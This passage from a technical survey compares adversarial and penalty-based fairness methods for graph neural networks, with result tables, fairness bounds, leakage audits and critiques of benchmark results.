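| EDITS | 0.905 / 0.009 | 0.879 / 0.008 | 0.966 / 0.028 |
| FairGNN | 0.683 / 0.008 | 0.808 / 0.019 | 0.873 / 0.007 |
| FairVGNN | 0.852 / 0.051 | 0.851 / 0.036 | 0.745 / 0.032 |

FairProp cut the gap by about 86–96% and kept at least 98% of APPNP's AUC. EDITS had a higher AUC on all three graphs but left a larger gap. FairGNN and FairVGNN did worse than FairProp on both measures on every graph, but both were built for node classification, and Kariotakis and Konar had to replace the models' output layers.

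In node regression, the measures are mean absolute error and the difference between the groups' average predictions:

| Model | German | Pokec-z | Pokec-n |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPNP | 0.404 / 0.089 | 0.199 / 0.091 | 0.199 / 0.152 |
| FairProp | 0.481 / 0.000 | 0.200 / 0.000 | 0.199 / 0.000 |
| EDITS | 0.414 / 0.024 | 0.587 / 0.006 | 0.586 / 0.020 |
| FnRGNN | 0.521 / 0.022 | 0.249 / 0.004 | 0.239 / 0.020 |
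| FairGNN | 0.415 / 0.070 | 0.600 / 0.100 | 1.826 / 0.453 |
| FairVGNN | 0.407 / 0.049 | – | – |

On the Pokec graphs, FairProp removed the gap with almost no increase in error. On German, it raised the error by 19%, while EDITS removed 73% of the gap and raised the error by only 2%. A relaxed version of FairProp, meant for such cases, leaves a feature unchanged if its group means differ by less than a chosen tolerance, and otherwise shifts it only until they differ by that tolerance. This version lowered the error on German to 0.448 but left a larger gap.

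The projection equalises averages over all the nodes it covers, but a subset such as a test set would normally still have a small gap. The gaps of exactly zero therefore presumably describe the whole graph.

### Using the attribute at prediction time

FMP, GMMD and FairProp use s inside message passing, so they need it for the people they make predictions about, whereas FairGNN's classifier does not need s after training. In a social network where few people disclose the attribute, FairProp has no group mean to subtract for most users. A developer could substitute estimates of s, but noisy estimates would cause the same difficulty as in FairGNN.

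These methods also treat people differently because of their group. In the four-node example, approving everyone whose projected embedding exceeds 1.5 means approving members of group 0 above −0.5 and those of group 1 above 3.5 on the original scale. With a linear output layer, a single projection at the end is always equivalent to a separate cutoff for each group. FairProp's shifts also depend on a node's links, but two people with the same features and neighbours can still get different predictions if their groups differ. A lender barred from using gender in its decisions could not use such a model, but an adversarially trained encoder that does not take gender as an input might be acceptable.

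Equal means also do not make the embeddings safe to reuse for other purposes, as the nonlinear probe of MONET's embeddings showed. FairProp's experiments measure the gaps in predictions but not leakage, so it is unknown how much of the attribute a probe could recover from its embeddings.

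## What removing sensitive information guarantees and what it costs

The methods covered so far aim at three different goals. Independence means that the embeddings h have the same distribution in both groups. Demographic parity means a ΔDP of zero, and equal opportunity means a ΔEO of zero.

An adversary that acts on embeddings aims at independence. Penalties on predictions usually aim at parity or equal opportunity.

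### How the goals relate

Independence implies demographic parity. Suppose a classifier receives only h and approves a node with embedding h with probability c(h). The approval rate in group a is then

P(ŷ = 1 | s = a) = Σ pₐ(h) · c(h), summed over all embeddings h

If p₀ and p₁ are the same distribution, the two sums are equal and ΔDP is zero. This holds for every function c, but not for a classifier that also takes another input related to s, as GRAFair's decoder does.

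Demographic parity in a classifier's predictions does not imply that the embedding is independent of the sensitive attribute. Suppose an embedding records each client's gender and whether they have a savings account, and half the clients of each gender have one. A classifier that approves exactly the clients who have savings accounts has a ΔDP of zero, but a probe can still recover every client's gender from the embedding.

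Independence also fails to secure equal opportunity. Take 100 clients in each group, half of them creditworthy, and an embedding that is a single binary feature:

| Group | Creditworthy, h = 1 | Creditworthy, h = 0 | Not creditworthy, h = 1 | Not creditworthy, h = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | 5 | 5 | 45 |
| 1 | 30 | 20 | 20 | 30 |

The feature h is 1 for 50 clients in each group, so it reveals nothing about s. A classifier that approves clients with h = 1 has a ΔDP of zero. But it approves 90% of the creditworthy clients in group 0 and only 60% of those in group 1, because h predicts creditworthiness better in group 0. Its ΔEO is therefore 30 points.

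No other classifier can use this embedding fairly either. If a classifier approves clients with probability a when h = 1 and b when h = 0, its ΔEO is 0.3 · |a − b|. This is zero only when a = b, which means the classifier ignores the embedding.

Large differences between the two gaps also occur in real data. *Adult* is a set of US census records often used to test income prediction. With gender as s, *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (2025) reports that a demographic parity penalty reduced ΔDP on Adult to 1.3 points but left ΔEO at 20.2. The paper's own penalty left ΔDP at 2.1 points and ΔEO at 2.4, with slightly higher accuracy.

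By the same argument as for parity, equal opportunity follows if h is independent of s among the truly positive nodes. If h is also independent of s among the truly negative nodes, equalized odds follows, which *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) describes as equal true positive and false positive rates. Wang, Khalili and Zhang aimed for this conditional independence by giving their discriminator the true rating along with the embedding.

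### The largest gap that embeddings allow

Training rarely achieves exact independence, so it helps to know how large ΔDP can be when some information about s remains. A classifier that makes yes-or-no decisions approves some set E of embeddings, and its ΔDP is |p₀(E) − p₁(E)|. The total variation distance is the largest value this difference can take:

TV(p₀, p₁) = max over E of | p₀(E) − p₁(E) | = ½ Σ | p₀(h) − p₁(h) |

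It therefore caps the ΔDP of any classifier that uses only the embeddings. Zhao and Gordon (2019) derive the same cap in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* from a general result that processing data cannot make two groups easier to tell apart.

For the binary feature that is 1 for 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 0, the total variation distance between the groups' distributions is ½ · (0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. ΔDP can therefore be at most 60 percentage points, and a classifier that approves everyone with feature value 1 and no one else reaches that limit.

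The cap can also be calculated from leakage, measured by the accuracy of the best possible probe. If both groups count equally, that accuracy is (1 + TV)/2, which is 80% here. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) states the bound in terms of the lowest achievable balanced error, the average of a probe's error rates in the two groups. Here that error is 20%, so the cap is 1 − 2 × 0.2 = 0.6, as before.

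A real probe may not be the best possible one, so its result only sets a minimum for the cap on ΔDP. If a probe reaches a balanced accuracy of 60%, then, apart from sampling error, some classifier on these embeddings would have a ΔDP of at least 20 points, and another could have a ΔDP of 50. If every later classifier will be linear, however, the best linear probe is enough to cap their ΔDP.

A discriminator's score can be close to chance even when a substantial ΔDP is still possible. The total variation distance, which caps ΔDP, is at most √(2 · JSD) and can come very close to that limit. For example, if a feature is 1 for 55% of one group and 45% of the other, the JSD is only 0.005, and the best discriminator scores −1.376, compared with −1.386 for guessing. A classifier that uses this feature can still have a ΔDP of 10 points.

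A small Wasserstein distance between embeddings gives no such cap, because shrinking the embeddings lowers the Wasserstein distance but not the total variation distance. But if the classifier's score changes by at most L per unit of distance in the embedding space, the gap in average scores is at most L times the Wasserstein distance. FairProp's bound also depends on the size of the classifier's weights.

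Mutual information avoids the problem of scale, but its estimates can be wrong. In *LEGO*, Yu, Fang and colleagues (2025) penalise it to remove several attributes from recommenders' user embeddings. To estimate it, they train a network q(s | h) to predict the attribute s from the embedding h. The estimate is the network's average log-probability on real pairs of users and attributes minus its average on randomly mismatched pairs. They note that this is an upper bound on the mutual information only if q is accurate enough. If q gives everyone the same prediction, the two averages are equal and the estimate is zero, however much the embeddings reveal.

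### What parity costs when base rates differ

A group's base rate is the share of its members who are truly positive. Zhao and Gordon proved that

err₀ + err₁ ≥ ΔBR − ΔDP

where err₀ and err₁ are the error rates in the two groups and ΔBR is the difference between their base rates.

The proof is short. Let b₀ and b₁ be the base rates and r₀ and r₁ the approval rates. Only wrong predictions can make a group's approval rate differ from its base rate, so |b₀ − r₀| is at most err₀ and |b₁ − r₁| is at most err₁. The difference between r₀ and r₁ is ΔDP. Therefore

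ΔBR = |b₀ − b₁| ≤ |b₀ − r₀| + |r₀ − r₁| + |r₁ − b₁| ≤ err₀ + ΔDP + err₁

If 60% of group 0 and 40% of group 1 are creditworthy, ΔBR is 20 points. The table shows the fewest errors possible at different approval rates:

| Approval rates, group 0 / group 1 | ΔDP (points) | Lowest error rates, group 0 / group 1 | Sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% / 40% | 20 | 0% / 0% | 0 |
| 55% / 45% | 10 | 5% / 5% | 10 |
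| 50% / 50% | 0 | 10% / 10% | 20 |
| 60% / 60% | 0 | 0% / 20% | 20 |

With groups of equal size, no model that satisfies parity can be more than 90% accurate here. With unequal groups, overall accuracy can be high even when the model makes many errors on the smaller group. If group 1 makes up 10% of the clients, a model that approves 60% of each group can be 98% accurate overall while making wrong predictions for 20% of group 1.

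The bound applies to every predictor, regardless of training method. Part of the utility loss therefore comes from requiring parity, and it affects both adversarial and penalty-based methods.

But the bound limits the total number of errors, not the number that debiasing adds. A model that already makes many errors may be able to reach parity mostly by changing who is affected by them. Zhao and Gordon's own experiment on Adult illustrates this. They trained a network with three hidden layers to predict whether someone earned at least $50,000 a year, and attached a discriminator for gender to the last hidden layer. The base rates were 31.0% for men and 11.3% for women, so ΔBR was 19.7 points. The last column subtracts ΔDP from it:

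| Adversary's weight | Overall error (%) | Sum of the groups' error rates (points) | ΔDP (points) | Lower bound on the sum (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversary | 15.7 | 27.5 | 18.9 | 0.8 |
| 1 | 16.2 | 28.6 | 11.3 | 8.4 |
| 5 | 16.6 | 29.5 | 3.2 | 16.5 |
| 50 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 2.8 | 16.9 |

Raising the adversary's weight from zero to 5 removed most of the gap and added only 0.9 points of overall error. Raising it to 50 reduced ΔDP by a further 0.4 points but added 3.5 points of error. The lower bound on error rose by only 0.4 points in that step, so the goal of parity explains little of the added error. The stronger adversary probably caused most of it by removing information that the task needed.

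Error rates for men and women also remained unequal, differing by 11.5 points without the adversary and by 11.2 with the largest weight. Zhao and Gordon prove that matching the groups' embeddings makes their error rates similar when the labels contain little noise and nearly the same decision rule is best for both groups, but neither condition necessarily holds in census data.

### When equal opportunity avoids this cost

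A perfect classifier has a ΔEO of zero whatever the base rates, so equal opportunity does not inherently require errors. In practice, the number of errors it requires depends on how predictable the labels are in each group. If creditworthy clients are harder to recognise in group 1, a developer has to approve more uncreditworthy clients there or reject more creditworthy ones in group 0 to bring ΔEO to zero. Equal opportunity also assumes that the labels are correct, so ΔEO leaves out creditworthy clients whom a bank has wrongly recorded as uncreditworthy.

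Training an embedding to be fully independent of the sensitive attribute s limits accuracy just as demographic parity does, even if the developer wants only equal opportunity. If the two groups have base rates of 60% and 40%, any embedding that allows perfect predictions has a total variation distance of at least 0.2 between the groups, so the best probe predicts s with a balanced accuracy of at least 60%. Removing that leakage makes it impossible to predict the label perfectly. Requiring independence only within each true label avoids this conflict, because the embedding can still reveal the label and whatever the label implies about s.

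### How to audit leakage

The discriminator's final accuracy is poor evidence that an embedding hides s, since the encoder trained specifically to defeat that discriminator. A sound audit has four steps:

1. Freeze the encoder and compute the embeddings.
2. Train new probes of several kinds, such as logistic regression, a neural network and an ensemble of decision trees.
3. Test them on nodes whose s was not used to train either the probe or the debiasing method.
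4. Compare the results with chance and with the same probes' results on embeddings trained without debiasing.

Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, showed why new probes are necessary. They trained a network to predict the sentiment of tweets, with a gradient reversal layer and a discriminator for the author's race, which was inferred from location and wording. Both races were equally common, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. After 50 epochs, the discriminator's accuracy was 49.0%. A new classifier with the same architecture, trained and tested on the same tweets, reached 56.0%. On tweets not used in the adversarial training, it reached 59.7%, which corresponds to a possible ΔDP of about 19 points.

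The adversary had still removed some information, since a new classifier reached 64.5% accuracy on embeddings trained without the adversary. Larger discriminators did not reduce leakage of race in the sentiment task, and with an adversarial weight of 5 the network no longer learned to predict sentiment. Using five discriminators together reduced the new classifier's accuracy to 54.8%, but with ten the network failed to learn the main task. Elazar and Goldberg concluded that developers should not trust the adversary's score during training.

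Bose and Hamilton (2019) tested graph embeddings with newly trained probes, but only ones with the same capacity as their discriminators. In *Fairness and/or Privacy on Social Graphs*, Surma, Backes and Zhang (2025) applied several debiasing methods to GNNs on NBA and both Pokec graphs, then trained a simple classifier to predict nationality or region from the embeddings. Most methods, including adversarial debiasing, achieved small ΔDP and ΔEO, but leakage was about the same across models and debiasing methods. A small prediction gap on these graphs is therefore weak evidence that the embeddings hide the sensitive attribute s.

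### The same audit for penalties

Penalty-trained embeddings need the same test. MAPPING's experiments include an attacker, but many others, such as GRAFair's and FairProp's, omit the test.

Hu and Song (2023), in *Independent Distribution Regularization for Private Graph Embedding*, audited both families on the same graphs. Two of the graphs are friendship networks from Yale and Rochester universities, and the other is Credit with marital status as the sensitive attribute. All the methods used graph autoencoders with 32-dimensional embeddings, and Hu and Song tuned the baselines to have similar utility. The table shows the accuracy of a neural network probe, in percent:

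| Method | Approach | Yale: class year | Rochester: gender | Credit: marital status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGAE | no protection | 85.8 | 69.0 | 66.6 |
| APGE | adversary | 67.9 | 63.0 | 65.9 |
| GAE-MI | adversary | 75.2 | 65.9 | 68.3 |
| VFAE | distance covariance | 68.7 | 58.2 | 62.2 |
| DP-GCN | orthogonal embeddings | 68.6 | 59.2 | 63.4 |
| PVGAE | independence penalty | 66.5 | 56.6 | 62.3 |

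On Rochester and Credit, all three methods without an adversary leaked less sensitive information than both adversarial ones. On Yale, APGE did about as well as those three. A second probe, a support vector machine, gave similar results. Hu and Song do not report the share of the largest group for each attribute, so it is unclear how close the probes' accuracies are to chance.

Hu and Song's method, PVGAE, trains a separate encoder to represent the sensitive attribute s and penalises correlation between that encoder's output and the main embedding. Zero correlation guarantees independence only if the two are jointly normal. Hu and Song assume they are, but if they aren't, nonlinear dependence could remain.

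They also ran PVGAE with half of the sensitive attributes hidden during training. On Yale, the probe correctly predicted class year for 68.8% of the users whose year had been hidden and 67.6% of the others. The difference was smaller on the other two graphs but in the same direction, so people who withhold an attribute may get slightly less protection.

Another audit shows how much the type of probe can matter. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Making Users Indistinguishable*, tried to remove gender from the user embeddings of film and music recommenders. Two years later the group repeated the experiments, and Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Reproducibility Companion Paper*, report the new results. The table gives the AUC of two probes, a neural network and XGBoost (an ensemble of decision trees), on embeddings from LightGCN, a simplified GNN for recommendation:

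| Embeddings | MovieLens-100K: network / trees | MovieLens-1M: network / trees | LFM-2B music: network / trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 0.69 / 0.66 | 0.81 / 0.75 | 0.71 / 0.65 |
| Adversary | 0.64 / 0.65 | 0.76 / 0.70 | 0.66 / 0.63 |
| MMD penalty | 0.41 / 0.52 | 0.40 / 0.42 | 0.48 / 0.49 |
| Pairwise distance penalty | 0.56 / 1.00 | 0.73 / 1.00 | 0.65 / 1.00 |

The pairwise penalty, which adjusts the embeddings after training, let the decision trees predict gender almost perfectly. It pulls every user towards users of the other gender, and the original paper's histograms show that each gender's embeddings collapsed into a narrow spike. The spikes are close together but do not overlap. A decision tree can separate them with one cutoff because it uses only the order of the values, while a neural network may miss such a small difference. The penalty shrank the embeddings without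 removing group information, yet leakage measured with only the neural network fell on all three datasets.

The MMD penalty did much better, but its AUCs near 0.4 are below the roughly 0.5 expected from a probe that can't detect gender. This is probably because the penalty matches the groups across all users at once. If the women in the probe's training data happen to have slightly higher values than the men, the remaining women must have slightly lower values than the remaining men, so the probe learns the wrong direction. An attacker who suspected this could reverse the predictions and turn an AUC of 0.40 into 0.60, which is still well below the 0.76 for the adversary.

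The adversary's poor result may be due more to poor training than to the limits of adversarial methods. In the original experiments on MovieLens-1M, the same method with LightGCN reduced the AUC to 0.53 for the neural network and 0.60 for the trees. In the rerun, with a different recommender on the same dataset, the AUCs were also close to chance, at 0.54 and 0.53. The MMD penalty was more consistent across the two studies, with no AUC above 0.55 for LightGCN in either.

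Newer penalties still leave information about the sensitive attribute s that nonlinear probes can find. *FairSplit*, which applies an HSIC dependence penalty to images and tabular data, divides each embedding into a part meant to be free of s and a part meant to contain it. When the encoder used fixed image features, linear probes predicted s from the first part with a balanced accuracy of 50–64%. A neural network with two hidden layers recovered s from that part in every setting. On Adult, the network's accuracy differed by at most 2.1 points between *FairSplit* and the comparison methods.

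## Studies that test an adversary and a penalty side by side

Most comparisons between the two families come from papers that introduce a new method. For example, the designers of the projection penalty, GRAFair and MONET all ran the adversarial baselines themselves. A comparison is easier to trust when the people running it designed neither method. In the 2023 paper on GMMD, Zhu and colleagues made such a comparison by testing FairGNN and a plain maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) penalty, both with a two-layer GCN, alongside their own method.

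### FairGNN and plain MMD with the same encoder

The plain penalty adds the MMD between the groups' predictions to the GCN's loss. FairGNN is a hybrid method, so its results do not isolate the adversary. The table gives means and standard deviations over five runs, in percentages or points:

| Graph | Model | AUC | Accuracy | F1 | ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | GCN | 74.11 ± 0.37 | 73.44 ± 1.09 | 82.46 ± 0.89 | 35.17 ± 7.27 |
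| German | FairGNN | 67.35 ± 2.13 | 69.68 ± 0.30 | 82.01 ± 0.26 | 3.49 ± 2.15 |
| German | Plain MMD | 72.41 ± 3.10 | 69.99 ± 0.56 | 81.70 ± 0.67 | 7.56 ± 7.49 |
| Credit | GCN | 73.87 ± 0.02 | 73.67 ± 0.03 | 81.92 ± 0.02 | 12.86 ± 0.09 |
| Credit | FairGNN | 71.95 ± 1.43 | 73.41 ± 1.24 | 81.84 ± 1.19 | 12.64 ± 2.11 |
| Credit | Plain MMD | 69.84 ± 0.85 | 76.13 ± 0.35 | 85.87 ± 0.37 | 2.28 ± 1.33 |
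| Bail | GCN | 87.08 ± 0.35 | 84.56 ± 0.68 | 79.02 ± 0.74 | 7.35 ± 0.72 |
| Bail | FairGNN | 87.36 ± 0.90 | 82.94 ± 1.67 | 77.50 ± 1.69 | 6.90 ± 0.17 |
| Bail | Plain MMD | 86.68 ± 0.25 | 84.41 ± 0.40 | 77.51 ± 0.67 | 7.33 ± 1.05 |

Neither method does better on all three graphs. The difference in ΔDP is clearly larger than the noise only on Credit, where MMD removed 82% of the GCN's gap and FairGNN removed almost none of it. On German, MMD's gap varied so much between runs that five runs are too few to distinguish it from FairGNN's. On Bail, neither method changed ΔDP noticeably, but MMD raised ΔEO from 4.96 to 6.48 points, while FairGNN's ΔEO was 4.65.

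On both German and Credit, the method with the smaller average gap also had the lower AUC, so the two methods may just be at different points on a similar trade-off between fairness and AUC. Determining which method is better would require results at several fairness weights, and the table has only one setting for each.

Some rows may come from different experiments. The GCN's scores on all three graphs match those in the 2022 FairVGNN paper to the first decimal, so Zhu and colleagues probably copied them. They also report identical AUCs and standard deviations for FairGNN and FairVGNN on Credit, which looks like a copying error. If FairGNN's scores also came from the 2022 paper, its runs may have differed from the MMD runs in more than the debiasing method.

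The paper's dataset statistics also wrongly list 3,327 nodes for Credit and 19,717 for Bail, which are the sizes of the citation networks Citeseer and Pubmed. The experiments probably used the right graphs, since GMMD sampled 6,000 nodes from Credit, more than the 3,327 listed.

### Checking the scores against a constant prediction

If a model gives every node the positive label, both fairness gaps are zero, accuracy equals the share p of truly positive nodes, and F1 is 2p/(1 + p). As the FairVGNN results showed, accuracy and F1 are then 70% and 82.4% on German, and 78% and 87.6% on Credit.

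FairGNN's accuracy and F1 on German are both within 0.4 points of these values, and plain MMD's are within 0.7. Accuracy and F1 together also make it possible to estimate how many clients each model approved. Let e be the error rate and t the share of all clients whom the model correctly approves. Since F1 = 2t/(2t + e),

t = e · F1 / (2 · (1 − F1))

The model wrongly rejects p − t of the clients, so its wrong approvals are e − (p − t). For FairGNN on German, e is 0.303 and t is 0.691. Wrong approvals are 0.303 − 0.009 = 0.294, so the model approves about 98.5% of clients in total. The table shows the same calculation for the other models. The calculation assumes that the test nodes have the same class shares as the full data, so the rates are approximate.

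| Model | German: approved | German: ΔDP | Credit: predicted to repay | Credit: ΔDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 81% | 35.17 | 68% | 12.86 |
| FairGNN | 99% | 3.49 | 68% | 12.64 |
| Plain MMD | 94% | 7.56 | 91% | 2.28 |
| GMMD | 94% | 2.09 | 98% | 1.55 |
| Same label for everyone | 100% | 0 | 100% | 0 |

On German, the GCN rejected about 19% of clients and FairGNN only about 1.5%. The smaller gender group makes up 31% of the clients, so even if every client FairGNN rejected belonged to it, ΔDP would be only about 5 points (1.5/0.31). FairGNN's ΔDP of 3.49 is not far below that maximum, so its low value is no evidence that FairGNN distributed its rejections fairly.

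Most of the drop in ΔDP that MMD achieved on Credit could have come from rejecting fewer people in both groups. Rejections fell by about 72%, from 32% of card holders to 9%, while ΔDP fell by 82%.

Unbalanced labels can keep the demographic parity gap (ΔDP) small even without debiasing. Han, Chi and colleagues (2023), in *FFB*, trained an ordinary network on KDDCensus, a US census dataset in which 94% of people have the same label. They measured a ΔDP of only 3.6 points for gender and 1.4 for race.

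FairGNN's scores on Bail do not match those of a model that predicts the same label for every node. At the same accuracy, always predicting the positive label would give an F1 of about 91%, compared with the reported 77.5%, and never predicting it would give an F1 of zero. However, neither method reduced ΔDP on Bail.

### What AUC adds

A model that gives everyone the same score has an AUC of 50. FairGNN's AUC on German was 67 and plain MMD's was 72, so both models still tended to score good risks above bad ones. They approved nearly everyone because most scores were above the cutoff, and the gap might return at a stricter cutoff.

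Suppose four clients in group 0 have scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, and four in group 1 have scores of 0.65, 0.6, 0.55 and 0.52. At a cutoff of 0.5, all eight are approved, so ΔDP is zero. At 0.68, three clients in group 0 and none in group 1 are approved, so ΔDP is 75 percentage points.

Han and colleagues also report a measure that avoids this problem, the area between the two groups' cumulative score distributions. It equals the demographic parity gap averaged over all cutoffs from 0 to 1, and is 17 points in the example. Zhu and colleagues report neither this measure nor the gap at other cutoffs, so their results on German show only that both groups fare similarly when the model approves almost everyone. The GRAFair results of Zhang and colleagues have the same limitation.

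On German, MMD's AUC was 5 points higher than the adversary's. This difference in utility does not establish that MMD gives the better trade-off, because nobody knows how large either gap would be at a stricter cutoff.

### FairAC with and without its adversary

FairAC (Guo, Chu and Li, 2023) creates embeddings for nodes whose features are all missing. An autoencoder first embeds the nodes that have features. An attention mechanism then gives each remaining node a weighted average of its neighbours' embeddings. A discriminator tries to predict the sensitive attribute s from both kinds of embedding, and a weight β sets how strongly the model trains against the discriminator.

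The original paper claimed that adversarial learning was necessary for good group fairness. de Jong, Meijer and colleagues (2024), in *Reproducibility study of FairAC*, tested this claim with BaseAC, the same model without the discriminator. BaseAC has no divergence penalty either, so the comparison measures what the adversary adds but does not show whether a penalty could replace it. These are the results for ΔDP on Pokec-z, with region as the sensitive attribute and three runs per model:

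| Nodes without features | GCN | FairGNN | BaseAC | FairAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.52 | 1.97 | 0.08 ± 0.01 | 0.26 ± 0.28 |
| 30% | 1.72 | 1.56 | 0.35 ± 0.15 | 0.55 ± 0.10 |
| Higher share | 2.75 | 2.40 | 0.13 ± 0.20 | 0.05 ± 0.05 |
| Highest share | 5.10 | 2.96 | 0.32 ± 0.39 | 0.23 ± 0.37 |

Without an adversary, ΔDP was below 0.4 points in all four rows, and in two of them it was lower than with the adversary. The adversary lowered ΔEO in three rows, most clearly in the row with the highest share of nodes without features, where it fell from 0.67 to 0.03 points. But BaseAC's standard deviation there was 0.65, so three runs are too few to confirm an effect. Accuracy differed by less than a point between the two models, and AUC by at most 1.5 points.

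de Jong and colleagues still conclude that adversarial learning helps. They rely mainly on a second experiment, in which raising β generally improved fairness. They also suggest that the adversary is more useful when more features are missing, which fits the averages in the table but is within the noise. Neither experiment supports the stronger claim that an adversary is necessary.

How the code chooses its final model may explain why BaseAC looks so fair. From epoch 1,000 to epoch 3,000, the code trains a GCN on the current embeddings every 200 epochs. It then reports the fairest version with an accuracy of at least 65% and an AUC of at least 69%, out of up to 11 candidates. If the candidates' ΔDP values were independent and spread uniformly between 0 and 4 points, the lowest of 11 would average 0.33. In the same reproduction, an ordinary GCN had a ΔDP of 0.14 on NBA, compared with the 7.9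 that Dai and Wang had measured.

When de Jong and colleagues made age the sensitive attribute on Pokec-z, dividing users at 21, the gap remained large even after selection. ΔDP was 24.7 points for the GCN, 27.5 for FairAC and 39.8 for FairGNN, so both adversarial methods did worse than no debiasing. Age is important for predicting a user's working field, so a model could not easily reach the required accuracy without information about age.

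Lowering both thresholds to 50% brought all three gaps down to 0.1 points or less. Every model had an accuracy of 53.6% and an AUC between 54 and 55. De Jong and colleagues take this as a sign that FairAC can produce fair embeddings, but with much worse performance. However, the identical accuracies suggest that all three models, including the GCN, gave nearly everyone the same label, and such predictions can't show whether the embeddings reveal age.

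### FFB and fairret on data without links

The Fair Fairness Benchmark (FFB) of Han and colleagues is far larger than any of these graph studies. It covers 45,079 training runs, mainly on 14 datasets of tabular records and images. For tabular data, every method used the same two-layer network. The main comparison included five methods:

- DiffDP penalises the difference between the groups' average predictions.
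- Prejudice Remover penalises the mutual information between predictions and s.
- HSIC penalises the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion between the same two variables.
- AdvDebias trains against a discriminator that predicts s from the predictions.
- LAFTR trains against a discriminator that predicts s from an intermediate representation, and also has to reconstruct the original data from that representation.

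Han and colleagues trained each method with a range of fairness weights, including 15 values for HSIC and 14 for AdvDebias. HSIC had the best overall trade-off between utility and fairness, though it did less well on images. The results for AdvDebias were scattered and showed no consistent trade-off. Raising the fairness weight reliably reduced the fairness gap for most of the other methods, but not for AdvDebias.

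LAFTR is also adversarial, but its fairness was the most stable of all the methods during training, so the instability of AdvDebias is not a general property of adversarial training. LAFTR's reconstruction loss may help because it discourages the encoder from discarding everything, but the benchmark did not test this loss separately. Both methods used a gradient reversal layer, which updates the encoder and the discriminator simultaneously. In theory, simultaneous updates are the least stable option, but the benchmark did not test alternating updates or several discriminator steps per encoder step.

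FFB stops every run when the learning rate falls below a fixed value, which avoids FairAC's selection problem. Fairness fluctuated much more than utility during training on tabular and image data, so choosing the best epoch afterwards would have made the results look better than they were.

Han and colleagues also trained ordinary networks on ten different splits of each dataset to see whether there was a stable gap to remove. On Adult, ΔDP for gender was 16.7 ± 0.7 points. On German it was 7.4 ± 4.4, and they advise against using that dataset to assess fairness.

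Buyl and colleagues reused FFB's code for HSIC, Prejudice Remover and AdvDebias as baselines in *fairret*. The projection penalty beat the adversary in the main comparison, but the setup put these baselines at a disadvantage. Each baseline can take only one categorical attribute, while the fairness score was the worst result over several attributes, some of them continuous. The baselines are also always trained to make predictions independent of s, whereas the projection was trained separately for each fairness criterion. The projection still did better in a supplementary comparison that scored only the one attribute the baselines could use.

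*fairret* scores each group's violation relative to the overall approval rate. If a model approves 50% of people overall and 40% of one group, the violation for that group is |40/50 − 1| = 20%. Dividing by the overall rate prevents a model from looking fair just because it approves hardly anyone, but it does not help when a model approves nearly everyone, as FairGNN did on the German dataset.

A newer penalty on predictions, introduced in *Cauchy-Schwarz Fairness Regularizer* (December 2025), uses the same kernel averages as MMD but combines their logarithms. If A and B are the average similarities within the two groups and C is the average similarity between them, the penalty is log A + log B − 2 log C, whereas MMD² is A + B − 2C. The paper argues that this makes the penalty robust to differences in scale. But with a fixed kernel width, moving all predictions closer together still brings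 the penalty towards zero, because A, B and C all approach 1.

### Which tabular findings apply to graphs

The finding most likely to apply to graphs is that a penalty's weight controls the fairness gap more predictably than an adversary's weight does. It is likely to carry over because a penalty on predictions works the same way whatever encoder produced them. Dai and Wang saw the same pattern when they varied FairGNN's two weights on Pokec-z.

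HSIC is less certain to keep its first place on graphs. Its advantage was already smaller on images than on tabular data, and a shortage of labels and dependence between linked nodes can make HSIC harder to estimate on graphs. Plain MMD, another kernel penalty on predictions, had no effect on ΔDP on the Bail dataset.

The instability of AdvDebias may not apply to graph methods, because most of them attach the discriminator to the embeddings, which makes them more like LAFTR. However, message passing can increase the risk that the discriminator is too strong. The encoder also matters. On all three of their graphs, Surma and colleagues found that adversarial debiasing gave a GCN low disparity without reducing its accuracy, while in other GNNs lower disparity came with lower accuracy. FFB could not have detected such differences on tabular data because it used only one architecture there.

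FFB and *fairret* also measured only predictions, so they provide no evidence about leakage from embeddings. The warning about the German dataset does apply directly, because the German graph describes the same 1,000 clients.

Recent graph papers often include both adversarial and penalty-based methods but seldom treat them equally. In the 2025 tests of GNN-FC and the 2026 tests of FairProp, the penalty or constraint did better than FairGNN, but both ran FairGNN largely with settings from earlier work. Wang and colleagues compared their method, FairGLite, with six other fairness methods, including FairGNN and FairAC, on Credit, NBA and both Pokec graphs, but they did not test a plain distance penalty.

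## Graph benchmarks and what changes the ranking

Two broad benchmarks, from 2024 and 2025, each tested many fair graph learning methods under a single protocol. Neither included a plain divergence penalty such as MMD, so they mostly compare adversarial methods with methods that edit the data.

### Ten methods on seven graphs

In *A Benchmark for Fairness-Aware Graph Learning*, Dong, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested ten methods on five commonly used graphs and two new co-authorship networks. Dong also designed EDITS, one of the ten methods. They tuned every method by grid search, kept the settings with the lowest validation loss, and averaged the results of three runs. If that loss leaves out the fairness term, selecting settings this way favours low fairness weights.

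Seven of the methods aim at fairness between groups. The table gives AUC in percent and ΔDP in percentage points. A dash means the method ran out of memory.

| Method | Approach | Pokec-z | Pokec-n | German | Credit | Recidivism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | no debiasing | 64.2 / 10.4 | 67.1 / 14.7 | 67.4 / 32.4 | 62.6 / 20.6 | 84.6 / 8.5 |
| FairGNN | hybrid | 69.5 / 2.1 | 68.5 / 8.1 | 52.9 / 14.2 | 56.7 / 2.5 | 92.9 / 7.5 |
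| FairVGNN | adversary with feature mask | 71.2 / 6.3 | 70.1 / 5.3 | 65.5 / 3.1 | 68.8 / 9.9 | 84.7 / 6.5 |
| EDITS | Wasserstein penalty with trained critics | – | – | 60.0 / 0.2 | 61.1 / 10.7 | 92.3 / 7.4 |
| NIFTY | other: matches nodes to altered copies | 62.6 / 2.5 | 66.8 / 2.4 | 62.9 / 0.3 | 61.9 / 12.5 | 85.6 / 7.9 |
| FairEdit | other: edits links | – | – | 56.3 / 3.2 | 62.5 / 2.0 | 82.0 / 7.4 |
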